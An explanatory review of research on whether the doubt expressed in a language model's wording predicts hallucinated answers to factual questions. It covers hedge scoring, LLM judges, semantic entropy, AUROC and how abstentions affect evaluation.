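# Verbal Uncertainty as a Predictor of Hallucination in Factual Question Answering

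## What is uncertainty about the question, and what is uncertainty about the answer?

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually give an answer when asked for a fact, but some of their answers are wrong. Sometimes the wording of a response expresses doubt, either about the question ("this is too vague") or about the answer ("I think it was 1954"). Researchers want to know which kind of doubt better predicts a wrong answer.

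Take the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?", an example from Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. Here are four possible replies, of which the first two are theirs:

- "It's Bournemouth!"
- "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth?"
- "Which one do you mean, the 29th by population or by area?"
- "I don't know."

This is closed-book question answering, in which the model has no documents to consult and must rely on what it learned in training. Here, a hallucination is a wrong answer that a model gives instead of declining to answer. Ji and colleagues mark Bournemouth as wrong, so both replies that name it are hallucinations. Other definitions are wider or narrower. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, include unsupported and otherwise unreliable output. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*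 (2026) treats plausibility as a second dimension beside incorrectness, which makes it debatable whether a wrong answer that begins with "maybe" should count.

The other two replies are abstentions, since neither commits to a city. Classing a request for clarification with "I don't know" is better than counting it as an error, which raters sometimes do. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, among them Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, once in full and once with the main referent missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The rubric counts a reply as an abstention if it declines to answer or only asks for clarification. If a reply offers a candidate answer, that answer is graded. The two raters agreed on 92.5% of the replies that both scored for correctness, but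 both had been marking replies that only asked for clarification as wrong. The researchers had to relabel 247 of the 1,420 factual replies as abstentions.

### Verbal uncertainty

Verbal uncertainty is the degree of doubt that a model's wording conveys to a reader, whatever the model's internal state. Ji and colleagues define it through the listener:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

U is the utterance, C is the context (here, the question) and P is the proposition "Bournemouth is the 29th largest city in England". Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener would assign to P after hearing the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts it at 0.9 after "Bournemouth" and at 0.5 after "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The verbal uncertainty is 0.1 for the plain reply and 0.5 for the hedged one. P is the same false proposition in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the phrasing.

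Taken literally, the formula also depends on what the listener already knows. A geographer with the list of cities in mind would give P a low probability however the model phrased it. Ji and colleagues avoid this by having a second language model score how decisive each reply is, "judged solely based on the provided answer". A reply such as "I don't know" is a different problem, because it asserts no P. By convention, their scoring instructions give a reply that dodges the question a decisiveness of zero, which is maximal verbal uncertainty. The example in those instructions, "I don't know which episode you're referring to", expresses doubt about the question. Doubt about the question and ignorance of the answer therefore get the same score, so high verbal uncertainty does not show what the doubt is about.

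### Three meanings of the contrast

Researchers distinguish uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about the answer in three ways. The distinction can be about what the words expressing uncertainty refer to, when the model states its confidence, or where in the model's internal state researchers measure the uncertainty. A finding about one of these doesn't necessarily hold for the others.

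A question-directed expression attributes the doubt to the question, as in "this is too vague" or "nobody knows". An answer-directed expression, or hedge, expresses doubt about the model's own answer. Linguists have long studied hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites George Lakoff, who used them in 1973 to challenge the view that sentences are simply true or false, and Fraser, who saw them as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to a statement.

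Uncertainty about the question and uncertainty about the answer are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Ji and colleagues made one list of phrases for subjective uncertainty (the speaker does not know) and another for universal uncertainty (it is not known, or the question makes no sense). "I'm not aware of any definitive answer" appears on both. The subjective list also contains "There's too much ambiguity to provide an answer", which reads more like a criticism of the question. "I don't know" is hard to classify as uncertainty about either the question or the answer, because the speaker neither criticizes the question nor gives an answer to hedge.

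**When the model states its confidence.** A model can give its chance of being right before it answers or afterwards. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a method for training models that reason at length before answering, write the two quantities as

p_question = P(c = 1 | x) and p_answer = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

where x is the prompt, z the model's written reasoning, ŷ its answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct. Pre-answer confidence concerns all the answers the model might give to this prompt. If a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, the ideal pre-answer confidence is 0.6 every time. Ideal post-answer confidence would be close to 1 on the six correct attempts and close to 0 on the other four. Finlay and colleagues train each number accordingly, the early one against the share of correct attempts and the late one against the result of the particular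 attempt.

A case from Ji and colleagues shows how much uncertainty about a question can differ from uncertainty about an answer. They asked a Llama 3.1 model which substance chemists had been trying to synthesise when the dye mauveine was discovered in 1856. All ten sampled replies correctly gave quinine. But the single reply they generated at a low randomness setting, meant to capture the model's most likely answer, was "Quinoline". A pre-answer confidence near 1 would have described the model's grasp of this question quite well, but it would not have helped identify that answer as wrong.

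A model can also have low pre-answer confidence when the question is clear. Even if the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" were made completely precise, most models might still be unable to answer it.

The distinction is harder to follow because "query-level" uncertainty has two meanings in the literature. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use the term for an estimate made before the model generates any tokens. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it for a property of the whole distribution of possible answers. Semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is asked repeatedly, is query-level in the second sense but not the first, since Ji and colleagues need ten generated answers to measure it. The 2026 paper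 also notes that the field has no accepted formal definition of uncertainty and that some authors treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as synonyms.

**Where the signal is read.** For every token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers at each layer, called internal activations or hidden states. Each layer works from the previous layer's activations for that token and all earlier tokens. The activations at the last token of a question can therefore reflect the whole question, and those at the last token of an answer can reflect both the question and the answer.

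A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some property from these numbers. The linear probe that Mrykhin and Malykh describe estimates the chance of a hallucination as σ(w·u), where u is the list of activations at one token and one layer, w is a list of learned weights, and σ squeezes the weighted sum to between 0 and 1. The language model stays unchanged. Mrykhin and Malykh distinguish a "to-be-generated" setting, where the probe works before any answer exists, from a "second-last-token" setting, where the model has already processed the answer.

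The last token is convenient to probe but often not the best choice. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes did markedly better on the tokens that spell out the exact answer. The layer also matters. Chen and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B was given mathematical questions, its activations at layer 27 separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than those at the final layer.

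### How the meanings come apart

Ji and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times when McDonald's sold one million burgers. Three replies gave a date in 1954 or 1955, which the researchers marked as hallucinated. Four declined to answer, mostly with "unable to verify". One asked which McDonald's the user meant, and two discussed the company's history instead. The wording of these replies ranges from full assurance to doubt about the question. But the model processed the same question each time, and sampling begins only after the question's last token. The activations at that token were therefore the same for all ten replies, so any probe that reads them must give all ten the same score.

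The probe that Ji and colleagues train for verbal uncertainty mixes the meanings in another way. It takes its input from the last token of the question, so by position it is a question signal. But it predicts how much doubt the wording of the reply will express, which may include hedging about the answer.

| Signal | What the words refer to | When it is available | Where it is read |
|---|---|---|---|
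| "Which McDonald's do you mean?" | The question | In place of an answer | Text only |
| "I think it was 1955" | The answer | With the answer | Text only |
| "I have a 60% chance of getting this right" | The answer still to come | Before the answer | Text only |
| "Only 40%, because the question is vague" | The question | After the answer | Text only |
| Verbal uncertainty probe of Ji and colleagues | No words yet; it predicts the reply's wording | Before the answer | Last token of the question |

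### Why wording and internal uncertainty differ

A model chooses each token from a probability distribution. Before it names a city, the probability may be spread over a dozen of them, but the text shows only the one it picks. The model does not have to add "maybe", and whether it does depends on habits of phrasing it acquired in training. Ji and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely governs these habits in the models they tested. Pushing the activations along it made the replies more doubtful, and pushing the other way made them more assertive. Incentives may also matter. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and co-authors that tests which score only accuracy give no credit for abstaining, so guessing earns the most points.

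Verbal and semantic uncertainty are only loosely connected. In Llama-3.1-8B, their correlation was 0.59 on the question set TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure probably understates the connection. For 31% of a sample of PopQA questions, the model declined to answer in every reply, and ten versions of "I don't know" have high verbal uncertainty but almost no semantic uncertainty, because they all mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the measure, since the model ought to decline those questions. Liu, Rudner and Cohan (2025) support the general finding in *MetaFaith*. They tested a wide range of models and prompts and concluded that models largely fail to make their wording reflect their intrinsic uncertainty.

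### The question sets

Four sets of short factual questions recur in this research:

- TriviaQA has 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts, together with evidence documents that closed-book tests leave out.
- NQ-Open derives from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google, with answers from English Wikipedia.
- PopQA has 14,000 questions about particular people, places and works, generated from the database Wikidata and labelled with Wikipedia page views, so that researchers can tell famous subjects from obscure ones.
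- SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short fact-seeking questions; Finlay and colleagues use it to test models on material unlike their training data.

### Why the comparison matters in practice

If a signal is available from the question alone, a system can use it to stop a wrong answer before the model writes it. Chen and colleagues list what the system could do instead: abstain, look up documents, reason for longer, or pass the question to a larger model. Computing the signal takes only one pass over the question, which the model has to make anyway. A hedge or a post-answer confidence estimate is available only after the model has spent the compute to write the answer. Semantic uncertainty takes even more compute because it requires generating ten answers and sorting them by meaning.

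Probing only the question takes less compute than sampling answers, but it can be worse at detecting hallucinations. Ji and colleagues built a hallucination detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that combined verbal and semantic uncertainty, and compared a version that sampled answers with one that used only probes on the question. They describe the two as similarly accurate, and both classified a similar share of replies correctly. But the version without sampling had a lower AUROC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucination above a random other reply, with 0.5 for guessing. It fell from 0.76 to 0.75 on PopQA, from 0.80 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.66 to 0.57 on NQ-Open, where the version without sampling was not much better than guessing.

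*DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector with options in between. It can read the question while the model is already writing, so the check adds no delay, or it can wait for part of the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a test whose answers involve several steps of reasoning, the AUROC was 4.9 points higher when the detector read the whole answer than when it read only the first 5%. Answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions are often a single token, so there is no partial answer to check. Stopping such an answer early also saves little computing, unless the model would have reasoned at length first.

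## How are expressions of uncertainty turned into scores?

To test whether doubt in a model's wording predicts a wrong answer, researchers have to turn the wording into a number. They can count hedge words, have people or another language model rate each reply, or measure how closely a reply resembles stock phrases of doubt. They can also ignore the wording and ask the model how confident it is. These methods can disagree, even when they are closely related. "I don't know which episode you're referring to" gets the highest possible score for decisiveness in one scheme and the lowest in another that reuses most of the first one's instructions.

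### Unprompted and invited hedges

Much depends on whether the researcher asks the model to hedge, because some models never do so unprompted. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini questions from PopQA and Natural Questions, and asked for a full answer of at most one sentence. None of the answers contained a hedge, although some varied a good deal when the researchers asked again. Hedging therefore couldn't be used to predict which answers were hallucinated.

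The researchers then told the models to hedge when uncertain. The models hedged some answers, but the hedging was only weakly related to how consistent the answers were. The instruction could also change the answer itself. With the plain prompt, a model named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress*. With the instruction and a few worked examples, it replied "probably Alex van Warmerdam", so the hedge doesn't show how sure the model was about Pinter. When asked about the producer of "Right Now", the model said it wasn't certain which one the user meant, since several songs and projects have that title. That doubt was about the question, but the researchers had asked only for hedges on the answer.

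Ji and colleagues use nearly the same instruction. One of their prompts only requests an answer, and the other, which they use to measure verbal uncertainty, also tells the model to hedge if it is unsure. Their scores therefore describe prompted hedging, which may differ from what an ordinary user reads. Sadi and colleagues code only unprompted hedges, which their five open models produced in a minority of answers. A weak result for unprompted hedges doesn't show that prompted hedges would also be weak predictors of hallucination.

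### Counting hedge words

The simplest method is to count hedge words, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted how many words from a published list of hedges appeared in each reply. They call this total In-Dialogue Uncertainty, and they applied it to replies from Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had not been asked to express uncertainty. The method needs no second model or extra answers, and anyone can check a score by hand.

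Counting hedge words barely helped to detect wrong answers. The average AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, for the chat versions of the models across five question sets that ranged from trivia to school mathematics. It was 0.51 on TriviaQA and 0.43 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, so correct answers on CoQA tended to contain more hedge words than wrong ones. The count was better at telling unanswerable questions, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, from answerable ones. The AUROC for this task was 0.75, and a cut-off that caught about half of the unanswerable questions wrongly flagged only 10% of the answerable ones.

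The count doesn't record what a hedge refers to, so this result doesn't show that doubts about the question are more useful than doubts about the answer. Asked the Einstein question, a model might write "perhaps he would have liked white", which hedges an answer, or "it may not be possible to know", which expresses doubt about the question, and each would add to the same total.

Counting hedge words also ignores how strong each hedge is. Yona and colleagues point out that any method that only checks whether a hedge is present treats "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" the same. A longer reply has more room for hedge words, whatever its overall tone. And a reply that only expresses doubt about the question, such as "Which McDonald's do you mean?", would probably score zero because it contains no hedge word.

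### Human coding

People can read a hedge in context, but they have to agree on the categories. Sadi and colleagues coded answers as "hedged" (phrases such as "I think" and "might"), "qualified" (words such as "likely" and "generally"), or "assertive" (words such as "definitely"). They also coded plain statements with no marker as "qualified" by default.

Two of the researchers scored the replies, each taking about half, and both scored a shared sample of 600 so that they could measure agreement. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

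κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of replies and would have agreed on 60% by chance, κ is 0.5. The first round of hedge coding gave a κ of 0.498. The raters then re-read their definitions and rescored the column, as their protocol allowed, and κ rose to 1.0 on 359 replies.

Agreement rose from 0.498 to perfect in one step, which suggests that the raters had been applying different rules and settled on one by re-reading. This doesn't show that the rule is good. "It was 1955" and "It was likely 1955" get the same code, although a reader would take them differently. Few answers reach the top level (only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive), so in practice the scale has two values, hedged and not hedged.

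The coding covers almost only expressions of uncertainty about the answer. Requests for clarification count as abstentions, so they are excluded before hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones. The most direct way to compare the two kinds of wording would be for human coders to record what each doubt refers to, but this scheme has no category for that. Human coding is also slow. The study had 5,620 replies, and scoring ten samples per question instead of one would have meant coding ten times as many.

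### A language model as judge

Several teams use a second language model to score the uncertainty expressed in a reply. Yona and colleagues, who used Gemini Ultra as the judge, wrote the instructions that others have adapted. The judge receives a question, a reply and a few scored examples. It extracts each assertion and rates its decisiveness from 0 to 1, which is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion being true. Verbal uncertainty is one minus decisiveness.

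Ji and colleagues simplified the procedure, so that their judge gives one score to the whole reply. Their prompt contains four examples, shortened here, about the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which the character JJ becomes a profiler:

| Reply | Decisiveness | Verbal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| I think it's season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Season 6, either the first or second episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
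| I'm not really sure, but I think it may be episode 2 in season 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| I don't know which episode you're referring to | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The middle rows look odd because a reply with three expressions of doubt scores as more decisive than one that names two episodes without hedging. The 0.5 for naming two episodes made sense in the original, where the judge splits "either the first or second" into two assertions. Someone who learns that it was one of two episodes would give each a probability of one half. Ji and colleagues kept the score, but their judge instead estimates how certain the model is that its answer is true. By that measure, a flat statement that it was one of the two could deserve a 1.

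The last row, on replies that dodge the question, matters more. Yona and colleagues record such a reply as an empty assertion with a decisiveness of 1.0, then exclude all such replies from their results. This removed only about 1% of replies under the plain prompt and 10% under the instruction to hedge. Ji and colleagues keep these replies and score them 0.0. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reuses the version that assigns 1.0. Anyone who used that version without excluding these replies would score every "I don't know" as completely confident.

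The treatment of abstentions can change an uncertainty score substantially. Ji and colleagues collected ten replies about McDonald's millionth burger, of which three give a date without hedging and seven give no date. The average verbal uncertainty is 0.7 if a judge scores the seven as maximally uncertain and the three as fully certain, but 0 if the seven are excluded. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 43% of PopQA questions, so the treatment of abstentions could easily affect its score on that set more than all its hedging with phrases like "maybe" and "I think". Including abstentions mixes ignorance and doubt about the question into what would otherwise be a measure of hedging about the answer.

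Ji and colleagues sample several replies to each question, have the judge score each one and take the mean, so the score describes the question rather than any single reply. A wrong answer stated without hedging can therefore have high verbal uncertainty if the model hedged or declined in the other samples. The mean may help to predict errors, but a user who sees only one answer doesn't know how the model replied in the other samples.

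There is good evidence that judges read ordinary hedges much as people do. Yona and colleagues took 100 answers, rewrote each to include a hedge such as "highly likely", and compared the judge's mean score for each hedge with the probabilities that people had given those phrases in a survey. The two broadly agreed. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares several judges with human annotations and finds the highest correlations for Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge that Liu and colleagues also chose. The evidence is weaker for question-directed expressions, such as "Which McDonald's do you mean?", because they don't suggest a probability that the judge's score could be checked against.

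Scoring with a judge model requires one call for every sampled reply, in addition to the sampling itself. To find the internal direction for verbal uncertainty in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, which is roughly nine times their size. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* uses a variant that takes less compute, in which the judge sees a single sentence without the question and scores its tone from 0 to 100.

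### Similarity to lists of phrases

Ji and colleagues also tried scoring replies without a judge. They used their lists of phrases for "subjective" and "universal" uncertainty, which contain about fifty phrases each. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, processes the reply and every phrase. The similarity between a reply a and a phrase b is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

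cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A reply's score for each kind of uncertainty is its mean similarity to the phrases on the list for that kind. Scoring a reply takes one pass through the embedding model, since the phrases need embedding only once.

The two scores look like exactly what a comparison of answer-directed with question-directed expressions would need. But the lists don't divide the phrases that way, and they overlap:

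| "Subjective" list | "Universal" list |
|---|---|
| "I'm not aware of any definitive answer." | "I'm not aware of any definitive answer." |
| "There's no clear consensus on this issue." | "There's no clear consensus on this matter." |
| "I'd need more context to provide a better answer." | "We need more context to provide an accurate answer." |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but..." | "I'm not entirely sure about this." |

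The phrase about a lack of consensus is question-directed on both lists because it describes the state of knowledge, while "I'm not entirely sure" is closer to an answer-directed hedge on both. The universal list also groups open questions ("Nobody knows") with badly posed ones ("The question is too vague to provide a meaningful answer"), although a user could fix only the badly posed ones by rephrasing. Because the two lists overlap so much, they will give similar scores to many replies, regardless of what the uncertainty is about.

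Ji and colleagues didn't use the lists to find out which kind of doubt better predicts a wrong answer. They used them to check their internal direction for verbal uncertainty. For each scoring method, they took the questions with the highest and the lowest scores and averaged the model's activations at the last token of the question within each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the direction:

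r = (μ_uncertain − μ_certain) / ‖μ_uncertain − μ_certain‖

In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from the judge and from both lists were highly similar from the middle layers onward. Adding the direction from the subjective list to the model's activations also made its replies to TriviaQA questions more uncertain, according to the judge. These tests were meant to show that the direction didn't depend on the judge's peculiarities, and the overlap between the lists doesn't weaken that evidence.

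The experiment can't show that the model represents doubt about a question and doubt about an answer in the same way. The lists share so many phrases that they would pick out many of the same questions even if the model represented the two kinds of doubt separately. Testing this would require lists with no overlap, each scored against the correctness of the answers.

Another weakness of embeddings is that they reflect everything in a text. A long reply about a Russian opera with one "possibly" may lie closer to other texts about opera than to any phrase that expresses doubt.

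### Asking for a number or a verbal class

Researchers can avoid interpreting a model's wording by asking it to state its confidence as a probability, a percentage or a verbal class. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used ten ordered classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. GPT-4o and three open models, the smallest of which was Gemma 3 27B, answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions. In a separate pass, each model was given the question and its own answer and chose a class.

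This is post-answer confidence. A low confidence class may result from an unclear question or from gaps in the model's knowledge, and the class alone doesn't show which. Generating a number along with the answer takes only a few extra tokens, while requesting it separately requires another call.

Small models often state almost the same confidence for every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B to answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and to give a confidence percentage after each answer. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered 57.2% correctly. Because its stated confidence hardly varied, it barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). A linear probe on the model's middle-layer activations at the last token of the answer did much better, with an AUROC of 0.837.

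Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found similar overconfidence in five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, the models' mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and well above the token probabilities of their chosen answers. On easier tasks, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than token probabilities.

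More capable models can do far better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave an answer and a confidence together for each of 99 TriviaQA questions. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, but they are well above Gemma's 0.554 on the same question set. Asking for a number doesn't always produce near-maximum confidence; that depends on the model and the prompt.

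The program that collects confidence scores also has to be able to read them. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested several wordings of each task and recorded how often they could extract a number from the reply. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable number on only 0.2% of sentiment-classification items and fell below their 80% cut-off on all five tasks. With three other wordings, it cleared the cut-off in 12 of 15 cases. Averaging over the wordings would have given 60 to 70% and hidden that one prompt had failed almost completely. These tasks aren't open factual questions, but a study of factual questions that drops unreadable replies without reporting them could hide the same kind of failure, because its results would describe only the questions on which the model followed the format.

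Even when confidence is given as a readable number, the number depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. In one version they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and in another they asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. This moved 4 to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a system using that threshold to decide which answers to show users would treat them differently.

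Kumaran and colleagues found a more extreme case when they told models to abstain if their confidence fell below a stated threshold. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that worked best. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Results from a single poor prompt would have suggested that the model couldn't follow such a rule at all.

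### Semantic entropy

Researchers usually compare these verbal scores with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of how sure they sound. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure. The researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers count as having the same meaning if another language model judges that each entails the other. The program takes the answers one at a time and adds each to an existing group if it matches a member, or to a new group if it doesn't.

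If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose ten samples form groups of five, three and two. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The largest possible value for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning. Ji and colleagues divide by this maximum, as does *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations. The result here is 1.03 / 2.30 = 0.45.

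Other papers use the same name for slightly different calculations. The original method weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the words in that group's answers, instead of by the number of answers. Tomani and colleagues average −ln p_k over the groups without weighting by size, which would turn the 1.03 above into 1.17. Values from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

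The grouping step can put contradictory answers in the same group or compatible answers in different groups. Ji and colleagues report an entropy of 1.42 for the replies about McDonald's, from groups of four, three, one, one and one. The group of three contains two replies that give 1955 and one that gives 1954. If the 1954 reply had its own group, the entropy would be 1.61. Yona and colleagues give an example of answers that differ only in detail, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as Barack Obama's birthplace. The shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one, so they go into separate groups and raise the entropy.

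For that reason, Yona and colleagues count contradictions instead. They sample 20 further answers, and the model's confidence in its original answer is one minus the share that contradict it. This fixes the Hawaii problem but makes abstentions a problem again, because their judge doesn't count a reply that avoids the question as a contradiction. In the McDonald's example, the rule would give "1955" a confidence of 0.9 even though seven of the ten replies contain no date, because only the reply with 1954 disagrees.

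Semantic entropy treats abstention as one more meaning, so ten abstentions have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical correct answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer every time Ji and colleagues asked it which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding.

It also scored 0 on "What is a third divided by a half?", where it repeatedly divided three by a half and usually answered 6. A judge following the rules of Ji and colleagues would give the refusal the maximum verbal uncertainty but the arithmetic error a low score, because the model stated the error without hesitation. Larger models make such errors too. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

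## How are two uncertainty signals compared?

A stated confidence of 80%, a hedge and a semantic entropy of 0.45 are on different scales, so researchers compare how well each one predicts which answers are wrong. They use several measures, and the choice of measure can change the result. Ji and colleagues tested two hallucination detectors on NQ-Open with Llama-3.1-8B, one using the verbal uncertainty of sampled replies and the other using semantic uncertainty. The verbal detector classified 71.2% of cases correctly and the semantic detector 70.7%. But the verbal detector's AUROC was 0.54, only slightly better than guessing, while the semantic detector's was 0.65.

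### Counting pairs

AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. To calculate it, a researcher pairs every wrong answer with every correct answer and counts the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, counting ties as half. The AUROC is this count divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.3 and 0.6. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

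The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, so it works for both percentages and entropies. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, or which cut-off a system should use to decide which answers to display.

### How abstentions change the result

Now suppose the model also declines three questions. Under Ji and colleagues' scoring rules, each refusal has a verbal uncertainty of 1.0, whereas a question the model declines every time has a semantic entropy of 0. The table shows the AUROC for both cases, with the scores of the five answers unchanged.

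| Treatment of the three abstentions | AUROC if they score 1.0 | AUROC if they score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Counted as hallucinations | 14/15 = 0.93 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| Counted as non-hallucinations | 5/12 = 0.42 | 11/12 = 0.92 |

The two signals rank the actual answers identically, but verbal uncertainty looks far better when abstentions count as hallucinations, and semantic entropy looks far better when they count as non-hallucinations. The AUROC of 0.42 in the table comes entirely from the abstentions, so it doesn't mean that the signal ranks answers the wrong way round, as a value below 0.5 normally would.

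Published studies treat abstentions in three ways. Sadi and colleagues drop them, Ji and colleagues count them as non-hallucinations, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts them as hallucinations. The choice matters most on datasets such as PopQA, where Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer many questions.

Abstentions also affect simple hallucination rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) checked models' descriptions of people, places and other entities against a knowledge graph. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the graph 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% and Gemma fewer than 3%. A reader who saw only the hallucination rates might conclude that Llama knew more.

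### Yes/no signals and ties

Some signals have only two values. An answer contains a hedge or it doesn't. For these there is a shortcut:

AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2

The hit rate h is the share of wrong answers that the signal flags, and the false alarm rate f is the share of correct answers that it flags. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong answer scores higher if only it is flagged, which has probability h(1 − f). The two tie if both or neither are flagged, which has probability hf + (1 − h)(1 − f). Ties count as half, so adding the first probability to half the second gives the shortcut for AUROC, (1 + h − f)/2.

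In the study by Sadi and colleagues (2026), five open models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones without being asked to. The shortcut gives (1 + 0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57. The researchers report 0.56 for their three-level code, which also separates assertive answers from plain ones.

The formula also shows how ties limit AUROC. Even if the models had never hedged a correct answer, AUROC would have been only (1 + 0.247) / 2 = 0.62, because three-quarters of the wrong answers would still have tied with every correct one. A low AUROC for hedging can therefore mean that hedges are rare rather than misplaced. In this study, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so hedges were informative.

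Numerical confidence can have the same problem. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 TriviaQA questions and had them state a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, the models gave 95% or more on 91.7% of the answers. The AUROCs for these percentages ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and for most of the models they depended on the few answers with lower percentages. Rescaling the percentages afterward can't separate answers that received the same one. The models may still hold useful information that the percentages don't convey. Each question's average percentage across the models correlated at 0.50 with its difficulty.

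### Accuracy at a threshold

A system that uses an uncertainty signal needs a cut-off above which it treats an answer as wrong. Accuracy is the share of answers it classifies correctly at that cut-off, which an operator can't learn from AUROC.

Accuracy is misleading when most answers fall into one class, so it should be reported alongside the accuracy of a detector that always predicts that class. Meyer and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek Flash answered 90 of 99 TriviaQA questions correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90.9% accurate on those answers, although it would miss all nine errors and have an AUROC of 0.5.

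The result also depends on the cut-off. In the five-answer example, a cut-off of 0.4 classifies three answers correctly and a cut-off of 0.25 classifies four. A researcher who picks the best cut-off after seeing the labels will overstate how well the signal would do on new questions.

### Calibration

When a model reports 80% confidence, a user may want to know whether such answers are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and, as *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes, compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

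ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

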